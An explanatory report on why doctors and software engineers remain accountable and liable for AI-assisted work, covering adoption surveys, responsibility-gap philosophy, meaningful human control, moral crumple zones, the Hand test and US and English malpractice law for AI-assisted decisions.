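# Why human professionals remain accountable for AI-assisted work in medicine and engineering until systems reach general competence

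## What it means to answer for AI-assisted work

Doctors and software engineers now do a large share of their work with AI systems, which summarise research, mark suspicious areas on scans, and write and test code. In most settings a human still takes the last step before this work has any effect, and a person or an organisation still answers for it if it is wrong. Courts, licensing boards, regulators, insurers and employers help to enforce this arrangement. One reason for it is that present systems make mistakes, and that reason will weaken as the systems improve. Other reasons concern who can explain a decision, pay for harm or lose a licence, and better software does not obviously remove them.

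### Two invented cases

A radiologist opens a chest scan of a 58-year-old patient with a persistent cough. An AI tool has already processed the images, and its output is "no suspicious nodule". The radiologist looks through the images, sees nothing to contradict the tool, and signs a report calling the scan clear. Ten months later a second scan shows a tumour, and a colleague who rechecks the first scan finds a small shadow in the same place.

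An engineer at a payroll software company asks a coding agent to correct how the product rounds overtime. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, tests and changes software over many steps with little guidance. This one edits eleven files, adds tests, runs them and proposes the change. The engineer reads the agent's summary, skims the edits and merges them into the shared code that the company runs for its customers, and that month the product underpays 6,000 workers.

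"Who was responsible for these errors?" can mean any of four things. The simplest is who did the work. The agent wrote every line of the payroll change. The scan is less clear-cut because the tool and the radiologist both examined it, though the radiologist may have done little more than agree.

The final decision is the step after which an action takes effect, such as signing a prescription or merging a code change. Which step that is depends on how an organisation arranges its work. At the payroll company, merged code goes live automatically, so the engineer who merged it made the final decision without having written anything. At a firm with a separate release step, whoever approves the release makes the final decision. The same complication arises in hospitals, where the radiologist's signature makes the report official, and another doctor then relies on it in deciding not to order more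 tests.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and to bear the consequences if it was wrong. After an error, a radiologist owes an explanation to the patient, the hospital and perhaps a licensing board. An engineer owes one to colleagues and managers, will probably have to repair the damage, and could lose their job in a serious case. Sign-off is a named person's recorded statement that they have approved a piece of work and answer for it. A signed radiology report is a sign-off, and a logged approval of a code change can serve as one.

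Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. The patient can sue the radiologist and usually the hospital as well, but must show that the radiologist not only missed the tumour but also fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent practitioner of the same specialty would do in the circumstances. The underpaid workers will claim against their employers, and the employers against the payroll company, whose contracts with them set out what it owes. Nobody is likely to sue the engineer. The maker of either AI system could also face a claim for harm caused by a defect in its product (product liability), even though it knew nothing of this patient or these payslips.

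So the engineer is accountable but not, in practice, liable, and the hospital can be liable even though none of its managers saw the scan. Keeping the two terms separate prevents some mistakes in reasoning. An argument that AI companies should pay for more of the harm is not an argument that their systems should make the decisions. A hospital also does not escape liability by letting software make a decision.

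### From decision support to autonomous AI

AI systems also differ in whether and how a person reviews their output before it takes effect. Clinical decision support software, such as the radiologist's tool, gives a clinician information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. Autonomous AI produces output that takes effect without a person reviewing that case first. Many arrangements fall in between. Software may sort scans by urgency, so that a doctor reads every scan but the software determines which patients wait. Or it may act after a delay unless somebody objects.

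How much a system does unaided does not determine whether it is autonomous in this sense. The coding agent edited eleven files without help, but its changes did not affect anyone's pay until the engineer merged them. A system with the much simpler task of sending normal blood results straight to patients would count as autonomous.

Human oversight means arrangements that let a person monitor an AI system, understand its output, and override or stop it. It does not require a person to look at every case. A laboratory could let software release normal results, audit a sample each week, and keep the power to switch the software off. A person can also look at every case and still control very little. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, warns of review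 steps that exist formally but are too rushed or too poorly supported to give anyone real control. If hurried radiologists agree with nearly everything their tool produces, the tool is operating almost autonomously, even though it is formally decision support and the doctors still sign the reports.

### How widely the two professions use AI

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, surveyed 1,692 of them in January and early February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of the 1,342 who answered the question about which AI uses they had brought into their practice, 72% named at least one. That share rose steeply from 38% in 2023 and 48% in 2024, although the AMA lengthened its list of possible uses over that period. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) gives a higher, widely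 repeated figure of 81% for physicians who use AI in their practices. That figure includes another 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered, and the AMA labels the combined group "awareness or use", so 72% is the safer figure for actual use.

Much of this use is reading and paperwork. Of the physicians, 39% used AI to summarize research and standards of care, and 30% used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. So the radiologist in the invented case is still in a minority of the profession, though radiologists may well differ from physicians as a whole.

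The nearest equivalent for software is a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide by JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools. Between May and July 2026, 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% did so daily. This measure is stricter than the AMA's, which counts physicians who report any use at all. The JetBrains figures may also be too high. In *Agents on a leash* (2026), a poll of 1,100 people that the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow ran in late April, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% the year before. The respondents included students and executives, but the figure was also 59% among full-stack developers (those who build both the visible and the server side of an application), so the mix of jobs does not explain the gap between the two surveys. Differences in recruitment may explain it. According to the notes in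 Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow finds respondents for its larger annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so they are not a random sample of developers.

AI has become more central to software work than to medical work. Only about 23% of developers still write most of their code by hand, according to a second report by JetBrains (2026) from the same survey. Developers have been slower to use AI to run the live systems that customers depend on. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% use AI to generate code in areas they know, but 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

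Engineers have handed much of the writing to AI but kept most of the final decisions, and developers' answers about trust fit this pattern. In the annual survey, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 48% of developers trust AI output when they can easily verify it, while about 7% trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. In the April poll, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval.

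### Licences and lawsuits

Doctors and software engineers face different consequences when something goes wrong. A doctor needs a licence, which a board can suspend or revoke, and an injured patient can bring a malpractice claim against the doctor by name. Most software engineers need no licence, so one who loses a job over a disastrous change can take another without a board's permission. The people harmed will ordinarily pursue the company, which signed the contracts and has the money. A doctor is therefore usually both accountable and liable, while a software engineer tends to be accountable to the company, which answers to everyone else.

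Engineering has exceptions. Some engineers hold a professional licence and sign for safety-critical systems. Others work for themselves, so no employer answers to the customer for their work. This group seems to be growing. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, the share of respondents who were freelancers or otherwise worked in an organisation of one rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a single year. Whether they are personally liable depends on the contract and on whether the business is legally a separate company.

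Physicians know they are exposed to liability. When the AMA asked them to rank seven possible regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it, clear liability frameworks ranked highest, with 31% placing them first. Coverage under standard malpractice insurance was also among the things they most wanted before adopting a tool. Developers in Stack Overflow's April poll worried most about accuracy and security, but the comparison is loose because the poll did not include a statement about liability.

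### A description, a judgment and a condition

The claim that human professionals remain accountable for AI-assisted work until systems reach general competence combines three claims that need different kinds of support.

The claim that human professionals remain accountable for AI-assisted work is largely accurate as a description of present law and practice. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that in most US states health care providers are "the liable party should something go wrong with a patient", whether or not they used an AI tool. His summary is informed but doesn't have the authority of a court ruling, though it matches what hospitals evidently believe. In software, Melo writes that the human developer remains formally responsible for reviewing and integrating an AI assistant's suggestions.

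This description could soon be out of date. Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them, and said Utah was considering shared liability. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has already obtained malpractice insurance.

A survey of current law cannot settle whether this arrangement is right. The AMA supports much of it. JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AMA adopted policies at its 2026 annual meeting saying that AI systems used in patient care should operate under physician oversight. But in Tanner's account, the AMA also holds that accountability should rest with the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm, and should not fall automatically and entirely on physicians. These positions are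 consistent, because doctors would stay in charge of decisions while others took on some of the accountability for them. A sceptic may note that an association of doctors has an interest in both.

Melo's more neutral criterion is that responsibility is fair and effective only when people have control to match it. By that standard, the payroll engineer has little reason to complain, because there were eleven files to read and enough time to read them. An engineer whose employer expected two hundred such approvals a day would have a much stronger complaint, as would a radiologist with thirty seconds for each scan.

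The word "until" implies that this arrangement would change, or ought to, once AI systems were good enough. The final decision, accountability (the duty to explain) and liability (the duty to compensate) need not move together. A hospital might let software issue scan reports on its own and still have to explain every missed tumour, and the patient would still need somebody to pay compensation. Better performance bears most directly on who should make the final decision, and much less directly on accountability and liability.

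This report uses "general competence" as a working term for a system's ability to do a practitioner's whole job, including handling unfamiliar cases and recognising its own limits, at least as reliably as a qualified practitioner. It is not a legal standard, since courts measure practitioners against the standard of care and regulators clear medical software for stated uses.

That definition compares a system with a qualified human, who also makes mistakes. Radiologists, for example, missed tumours long before they used software. Doing the "whole job" is demanding because a system could beat every radiologist at finding lung nodules and still fail to detect that the patient had moved during the scan or that the file contained somebody else's earlier images. A system must also recognise its limits. A hospital can work safely with a system that has gaps in its ability if the system reliably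 passes difficult cases to a person, but not if it gives every answer with the same confidence. High exam scores reveal little about whether a system can do the whole job or recognise its limits. The standard is high enough that a hospital or a software company could sensibly hand over one narrow, well-tested decision long before any system meets it.

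## Why a person is held responsible instead of the AI

People defend holding a person responsible instead of the AI on four grounds: competence, incentives, compensation and answerability. These grounds often appear together, but they rest on different facts. An AI system that outperformed every doctor or engineer would weaken some of them far more than others.

### What the practitioner knows

A practitioner usually knows things about a case that never reach the software. A payroll engineer may remember that two customers round overtime under an old union agreement that isn't in any file the agent could read. A radiologist can phone the referring doctor and learn that the patient has been losing weight. Patients also differ in what they want from treatment. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) lists as one benefit of human oversight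 that final decisions fit a patient's preferences and values, which AI systems often overlook.

A person may also notice that a task is beyond a system's competence when nothing in its output indicates a problem. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly. Most of the wolf photographs used to train it had snow in the background, and it had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Anyone looking at the picture would have caught the mistake, but the classifier's good results on photographs like those in its training set did not reveal it.

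The argument from competence is the most intuitive of the four and probably the least durable. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, points out that a human expert cannot supervise a machine that has better information or works too fast to follow. One of his examples is a system that finds lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for places with no experienced pathologist. He argues that requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the purpose, because a clinic that had the expert would not need the machine. This goes too far, because checking work can take much less effort than doing it, and engineers can often read a code change faster than they could write one. Still, the argument from competence holds only while the human improves the work, and how many errors reviewers catch has to be measured.

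### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. That goal favours placing liability on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, because that party then has a financial reason to prevent it.

Holding an AI system liable would have no such effect, because the system has no money or licence to lose. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue more broadly that holding something responsible is useless if other people's reactions cannot affect it. They also raise a difficulty for the incentive argument, which is that a programmer may prevent the next error by correcting the system, even if nobody is a suitable target for punishment. But somebody has to look for the fault and pay for the repair,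 and companies do so partly because they could be held liable.

The party that can prevent an error at the lowest cost varies from error to error. A radiologist is well placed to spot a shadow on one scan, a hospital can prevent many rushed readings by changing its rota, and the developer can correct a fault that recurs in every hospital using the tool. Calabresi's reasoning therefore supports holding some person or organisation liable, but it is not a general reason to choose the person who signed off on the work.

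In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand put a similar idea into arithmetic. Under the Hand test, skipping a precaution is negligent if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of that harm (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a doctor's check of an AI system's output costs $40 in time, and the error it might catch would cause $200,000 of harm. If the check prevents that harm in 1 case in 1,000, it is worth $200 on average, so skipping it is negligent. At 1 case in 10,000, the check is worth only $20, so skipping it is not negligent. The check's average value equals its $40 cost at 1 case in 5,000.

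The probability in this calculation depends on the reviewer as well as the AI. Suppose the system makes a harmful error in 1 case in 500 and the reviewer catches half of them, so the check prevents harm in 1 case in 1,000. That rate would fall to 1 in 10,000 if the system became ten times as reliable, or if the system stayed the same but the reviewer was so rushed that they caught only one error in twenty. The value of the check falls to $20 either way, but if the reviewer is rushed, the sensible response may be to give them more time instead of dropping the review.

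The size of the harm matters just as much. Even at 1 case in 10,000, the $40 check pays for itself once the harm exceeds $400,000. Under this test, as systems improve, minor decisions would therefore stop needing human review well before decisions that could kill or disable someone.

Malpractice courts mostly do not make this calculation. As Giorgetti and colleagues describe, they generally rely on experts to advise whether the care met established medical norms and guidelines. A doctor who skipped the $40 check could therefore be negligent at a risk of 1 in 10,000 if competent colleagues all performed it, and could escape liability at a risk of 1 in 1,000 if hardly any did. Courts will tend to change what they expect of a doctor using AI when the profession's habits change, which may be some years before or after the calculation would justify it.

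### Who pays and who explains

An injured patient may need money to pay for treatment and replace lost earnings, whatever caused the error. Giorgetti and colleagues distinguish safety regulation, which reduces the chance of harm, from liability rules, which secure compensation afterwards. If the AI system were liable, the patient could not collect compensation because the system has no assets.

The need for compensation requires only somebody who can pay, who need not be a doctor or anyone at fault. Matthias notes that societies already use insurance and taxation to spread the cost of accidents for which nobody is to blame. Fault-based malpractice law meets this need rather badly, because a patient gets nothing from the radiologist if a competent colleague would also have missed the tumour.

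An injured person may be owed more than money, since accountability also includes a duty to explain. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, cite the governance scholar Mark Bovens's definition, in which people owe that explanation to a forum, such as a licensing board, that can question them, pass judgment and impose consequences.

In *AI and Responsibility*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener (2024) calls a person answerable if others can sensibly ask for the reasons that person saw for acting as they did. A bystander can report what happened but cannot answer for it in this sense. In an example Kiener borrows from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the parents are entitled to an answer from the driver, and that a driver who shrugged off the death as bad luck would wrong them again. The answer may be short,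 such as an assurance that he took care, an acknowledgement of his part in the death, or an apology.

Patients need more than the fluent explanations AI systems can already produce for their output. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that the methods used to explain an opaque system only approximate how it reached a result, and that the explanations can mislead. Better methods might solve that problem, but even a perfect technical account would fall short of what Kiener describes, because it would commit nobody to anything. To answer for the missed tumour, the radiologist has to say why they trusted the tool and how carefully they looked at the images themselves, but does not have to explain the tool's inner workings.

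### The responsibility gap

The arguments so far assume that someone can fairly be held responsible. Matthias doubts that this is always true when machines learn. He starts from a common view that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what it will do, and accepts responsibility for the results by using it. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

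Learning systems disrupt this division. Their behaviour depends on numerical settings that no programmer wrote and nobody can read directly, and some systems keep changing while in use. Matthias argues that neither the maker nor the operator can predict a particular error, so it would be unjust to hold either responsible for it. He calls this a responsibility gap and does not think society can realistically avoid it by giving up such machines. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze adds that software development makes the problem worse because designers are causally distant from eventual outcomes and large teams dilute each person's agency.

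Whether someone is responsible for an error depends largely on whether responsibility requires foreseeing that particular error or only errors of that kind. Matthias argues that statistical knowledge is not enough. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, he writes, does not guarantee against errors and so does not help to decide who is responsible for one. In medicine, however, a doctor who prescribes a drug with a known rate of dangerous side effects remains responsible for the decision to prescribe, even though the doctor cannot tell which patient will suffer them.

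Lauwaert and Oimann base their reply on a similar intuition. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car during the seizure, but knew one was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive. They think this is enough to make the driver responsible. By the same reasoning, someone who knowingly uses an autonomous car is responsible when it hits a cyclist, even though nobody could have predicted that particular collision. They accept that a responsibility gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm.

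This is a good answer for whoever decides to adopt a system. It is less convincing for a radiologist whose hospital chose the tool and set the pace of work, because the radiologist had little say in taking the risk.

Kiener argues that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He imagines a driverless car whose software speeds up when the road looks clear, and sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes only because the software's mistake coincides with the tyres' poor grip. The software engineer and the owner are both answerable, and testers, regulators and safety consultants may be too. Holding all of them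 to account is impractical, and choosing one would be arbitrary and unjust.

Kiener argues that his view best explains cases like the lorry driver's, but admits that this argument is not conclusive. A critic can accept that many people owe explanations and still insist that nobody deserves blame, which is the gap that worried Matthias. Kiener responds by asking why blame would still be needed once everyone involved had given a proper answer. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates such a gap, while John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome.

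The dispute matters less for doctors and engineers than it might seem. Even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for an unpredictable error, a hospital can still owe the patient an explanation and the law can require somebody to pay.

### What counts as control

If people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, it matters what counts as control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments adopted it before anyone had defined it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control, and they intend them to apply to civilian systems too.

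They call one condition tracking, which requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and that it would have behaved differently if these had been different. The wolf classifier fails because it responded to the wrong feature of the photographs. A payroll agent that produced correct code by luck would also fail, because passing requires it to produce suitably different code when the overtime rule is different.

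The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system both to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. In their military example, the condition fails because programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen in a hospital. The developer's staff might know that a tool often misses small nodules near the heart and assume that the doctor will look there, while the doctor accepts responsibility for the report without knowing about the weakness.

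The two conditions explain why reviewing every case is neither enough for control nor always necessary. Someone who reflexively presses a button whenever a light comes on meets neither condition. But designers might keep a driverless car under control by giving it a separate lane, away from the cyclists it cannot handle safely.

Under this account, users should also find out beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should with a plane's collision-avoidance system, and designers must make this reasonably easy to find out. The account's weakness is that it leaves the hardest judgments open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that how reliably a system must respond, and to whose reasons, depends on the setting.

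### The moral crumple zone

Holding people responsible can go wrong when the blame falls on whoever is nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

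Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators were misled by the readings they did have, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the backup pumps. Journalists at first blamed human error, but plant managers had ignored filters that kept clogging and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

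The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the automation could no longer work normally and control passed to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish points to cockpit controls that gave neither pilot any feel for what the other was doing, and to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. Airbus, the plane's manufacturer, had also recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not on this aircraft. Automation has made flying much safer overall, and Elish does not oppose it, but she criticises designers and regulators for treating it as superior until something goes wrong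 and then expecting a person to take over at the worst possible moment.

Clinics and software companies can create the same conditions. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys an AI tool reported to outperform doctors. Its physicians now only check the tool's output and, because checking is quick, the clinic gives them more patients. Most would probably accept whatever the tool recommended. They would then serve as a "liability sponge", taking blame that belongs partly to the clinic or the developer. In software, Farrag and Saber found that the terms of Cursor, a coding tool, make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, while the product's documentation describes the tool evaluating suggestions itself and recording an approval.

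The strongest objection to holding the practitioner responsible uses the incentive argument against it. A hospital that can leave the blame with its doctors has less reason to give them enough time, even when more time would be the cheapest precaution.

Elish still thinks it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot be accountable to society in the same way. Her article is about public blame in the United States, not legal liability. In a negligence claim, the standard of care takes account of the circumstances, which should give an overloaded doctor some protection. But Elish also warns that public perceptions can influence official reports and that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

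The operator is not always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and both journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine or its maker. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the story became public, investigators had spent months on the case and found the manufacturer at fault. This suggests that good records and a prompt inquiry into the whole system can protect the operator.

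Another reply is to give people real control instead of relieving them of accountability. Giorgetti and colleagues recommend training and enough time to evaluate each output, and caution that explanations supplied by the software do not reliably help. But if a hospital bought a tool to save doctors' time, proper review takes back some of that time, and managers will be tempted to shorten the review while still requiring the doctor's signature. Sharing liability among the doctor, hospital and developer would weaken that temptation, though Giorgetti and colleagues note that the doctor may still bear more than a fair share.

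The case for human accountability still holds despite these problems. But they show that, in practice, Melo's criterion that control must match responsibility requires that the person have enough time, information and authority to prevent the error.

### If the AI were competent

The competence argument depends entirely on what the AI cannot do. It would no longer apply to reading chest scans if a system read them more reliably than any radiologist and passed every doubtful scan to a person.

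The incentive argument would partly hold. A routine human check might fail the Hand test, but somebody would still need a reason to watch for declining performance, correct faults and withdraw the system if necessary. The hospital and the developer control most of those precautions, so liability would have less effect on safety if it stayed with the radiologist.

Compensation would hardly change. Even an excellent system would injure some patients, and a company or its insurer could pay them, possibly more reliably than an individual doctor could.

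A company could also provide answers. A hospital might appoint a senior doctor to meet the patient, explain why the hospital had trusted the system with the scan, and say what it would change. The doctor would not have to have seen the scan, but would need to understand the system well enough to answer the patient's questions and have the authority to change how the hospital used it.

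## How malpractice law judges a doctor who used AI

Courts have no separate test for doctors who use AI. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that the United States has no blanket federal statute making AI systems share responsibility for malpractice. In the first invented case, the patient whose tumour the radiologist missed would therefore bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the AI tool would matter only as part of the evidence.

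### The four parts of a claim

The patient has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that money can compensate the damage. Each has to be more likely than not, and the whole claim fails if any one is not proved.

There is seldom much dispute over whether a doctor owed a duty of care. A radiologist who reports on a scan owes that patient reasonable care, and using a tool does not pass the duty on to the tool's maker. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), a white paper from the American surgical society SAGES, similarly states that in current practice the surgeon is responsible for any decision made while delivering care.

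To show a breach of the standard of care, the patient's lawyers need an expert, usually another radiologist, to testify that a competent colleague would have seen the shadow. The defence will look for an expert who disagrees. In the United States, a jury typically decides which expert to believe. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

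US courts traditionally compared a doctor with what other doctors customarily did. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports that some courts now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. That standard gives a jury more room to decide that a common practice was out of date. Under either standard, the use of an AI tool gives both sides new evidence. If a radiologist is sued for missing a nodule, the tool's output of "no suspicious nodule" helps the defense a little, because it suggests that the nodule was hard to see. It helps much less if the manufacturer had warned that the tool misses small nodules, or if the hospital's records show that the radiologist spent twenty seconds on the images.

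Causation is often harder to prove than breach. The patient must show that finding the shadow ten months earlier would probably have led to a better result. If the tumour was already untreatable, the radiologist's carelessness made no difference and the claim fails. If the complaint is about how a doctor used AI, or failed to use it, the patient must also show what proper use would have produced. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's guide to English claims, warns that this may be hard to reconstruct. A developer may have updated the software several times since the scan, and the current version may give a different answer.

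Damage is the patient's injury, which the court values in money by counting losses such as further treatment, lost earnings and pain. A doctor who carelessly accepts a bad recommendation but harms nobody owes no compensation.

### One dosing decision, eight outcomes

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how these rules apply when a doctor gets advice from an AI system. In their example, which later researchers have reused, an AI system recommends a dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. In Tobia and colleagues' version, the standard dose is 900 mg every three weeks and the non-standard dose is 4,500 mg.

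The AI can recommend either of two doses, its recommendation can be right or wrong for this patient, and the doctor can follow or reject it, which makes eight combinations. For simplicity, assume that one dose would help the patient and the other would injure her.

| AI recommends | Recommendation is | Doctor | Patient receives | Result | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg (standard) | right | follows it | 900 mg | good | no |
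| 900 mg (standard) | right | rejects it | 4,500 mg | injury | probably yes |
| 900 mg (standard) | wrong | follows it | 900 mg | injury | probably no |
| 900 mg (standard) | wrong | rejects it | 4,500 mg | good | no |
| 4,500 mg (non-standard) | right | follows it | 4,500 mg | good | no |
| 4,500 mg (non-standard) | right | rejects it | 900 mg | injury | probably no |
| 4,500 mg (non-standard) | wrong | follows it | 4,500 mg | injury | probably yes |
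| 4,500 mg (non-standard) | wrong | rejects it | 900 mg | good | no |

In half of the combinations the patient is not injured, so there is no claim. In the other half, liability depends only on which dose the patient received. A doctor who gave 900 mg followed the standard of care and is probably not liable, even after rejecting AI advice that would have helped the patient. A doctor who gave 4,500 mg departed from the standard of care and is probably liable, even if the hospital's AI recommended that dose. The quality of the AI's advice affects whether the patient is injured, but not whether the doctor met the standard of care.

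Real cases are harder to judge. A higher dose might improve a patient's chances without guaranteeing a better outcome, and nobody can observe how she would have responded to the other dose. Oncologists may also disagree about what counts as standard. Many US courts protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of the profession, so departing from majority practice is not automatically a breach.

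### Why doctors gain by using AI only to confirm

A cautious doctor following the table would prescribe the standard dose whatever the AI recommends. Price and colleagues concluded that doctors are safest from liability when they use medical AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway, as Ridley reported in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*.

This strategy can still help patients. An AI system that recommends 900 mg will alert a doctor who has typed 4,500 mg by mistake, and it may find the relevant guideline faster than the doctor could. But a doctor who follows the strategy rejects the AI's advice whenever it differs from ordinary practice, and some of that advice may be better.

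Suppose the AI recommends the higher dose for 100 patients. A doctor who follows the recommendation injures 10 of them and faces 10 claims that could succeed. A doctor who gives the standard dose instead injures 20 but, on the traditional analysis, should win every case. The incentive argument for holding doctors liable is weak here, because liability gives the doctor a financial reason to choose the treatment that harms more people.

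In a passage quoted by HealthExec, Price and colleagues predicted that relying on AI to depart from the standard of care would become a defence well before doctors became liable for rejecting its advice. The protection for respectable minorities helps explain why. Once a respectable minority of oncologists routinely gives the dose that the AI recommends, a doctor who does the same is much safer from liability. Rejecting the AI also remains safe as long as a respectable minority still does so. Either choice could therefore be defensible for a long time during the shift from the old standard to the new one.

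### When leaving AI out becomes a breach

The dosing example assumes that the hospital already has an AI system, but a patient could also complain that nobody used one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, considered this possibility in its non-binding July 2026 statement on AI harms. In the statement's example, as the law firm Clyde & Co describes it, a radiologist does not use an AI system that is effective at identifying cancerous tumours. A court might find that failure negligent. *FutureProof* (2026), a guide to the statement by the law firm Mills & Reeve, notes that the system in the example is also reasonably priced.

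*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out the two cases that English law applies to this question. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy after doctors gave him no relaxant drugs and did not restrain him. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The court found no negligence, because a doctor is not negligent when following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) clarified that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a judge can reject a practice that many doctors follow if they cannot give a defensible reason for it.

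*Bolam* protects a doctor who works without AI as long as responsible colleagues also work without it. *Bolitho* could remove that protection if those colleagues no longer had a good reason to avoid AI. English courts have already questioned failures to use diagnostic technology in cases that did not involve AI. Berz cites a 1999 ruling that it was illogical not to refer a patient who faced even a small chance of serious harm.

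Breast screening offers an example of evidence that might support such a claim. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and the readers' workload fell by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and it tested one AI system in one national programme. A clinic could reasonably cite both limits to explain why it had not adopted the tool, but that defence will weaken if further trials give similar results.

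Even with such evidence, an individual patient could struggle to prove causation. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers and ordinary screening 73.8%. Suppose AI-supported readers would find every cancer ordinary readers find, plus some more. Ordinary reading misses 26.2 of every 100 cancers, and AI support would find 6.7 of those, or about a quarter. So a woman whose cancer ordinary readers missed could not show from these averages alone that AI would probably have found it. She would do better to run her original images through the version of the tool available at the time.

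Berz goes further and argues that better average performance alone cannot create a duty to use AI. She reasons that the law judges a person's decision, and that a doctor can reasonably act only on what a doctor can understand. A tool that performs well on average can also make systematic errors in a minority group. In her account, the duty arises only after an institution has validated the tool and doctors have meaningful information about it. Before adoption, they need to know how the tool works and where it fails, and when using it they need some way to interpret each output.

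Her requirement that institutions validate AI systems is persuasive, since no single radiologist can test a product on thousands of scans. The demand for interpretable outputs is easier to dispute. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because good trials show that the drugs are effective. An equally well-tested AI system might deserve similar treatment if its trials included patients like the one being treated. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that failing to use AI is not yet negligent.

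### How an English claim differs

An English court would reach much the same result as the table for most of the dosing combinations. But a judge would decide the claim without a jury, and a patient treated by the National Health Service (NHS) will normally claim against the NHS organisation, not the doctor personally. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, and its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* confirms that its existing schemes cover care involving AI. An English hospital doctor therefore has less to lose financially than an American colleague, though both still need to justify what they did.

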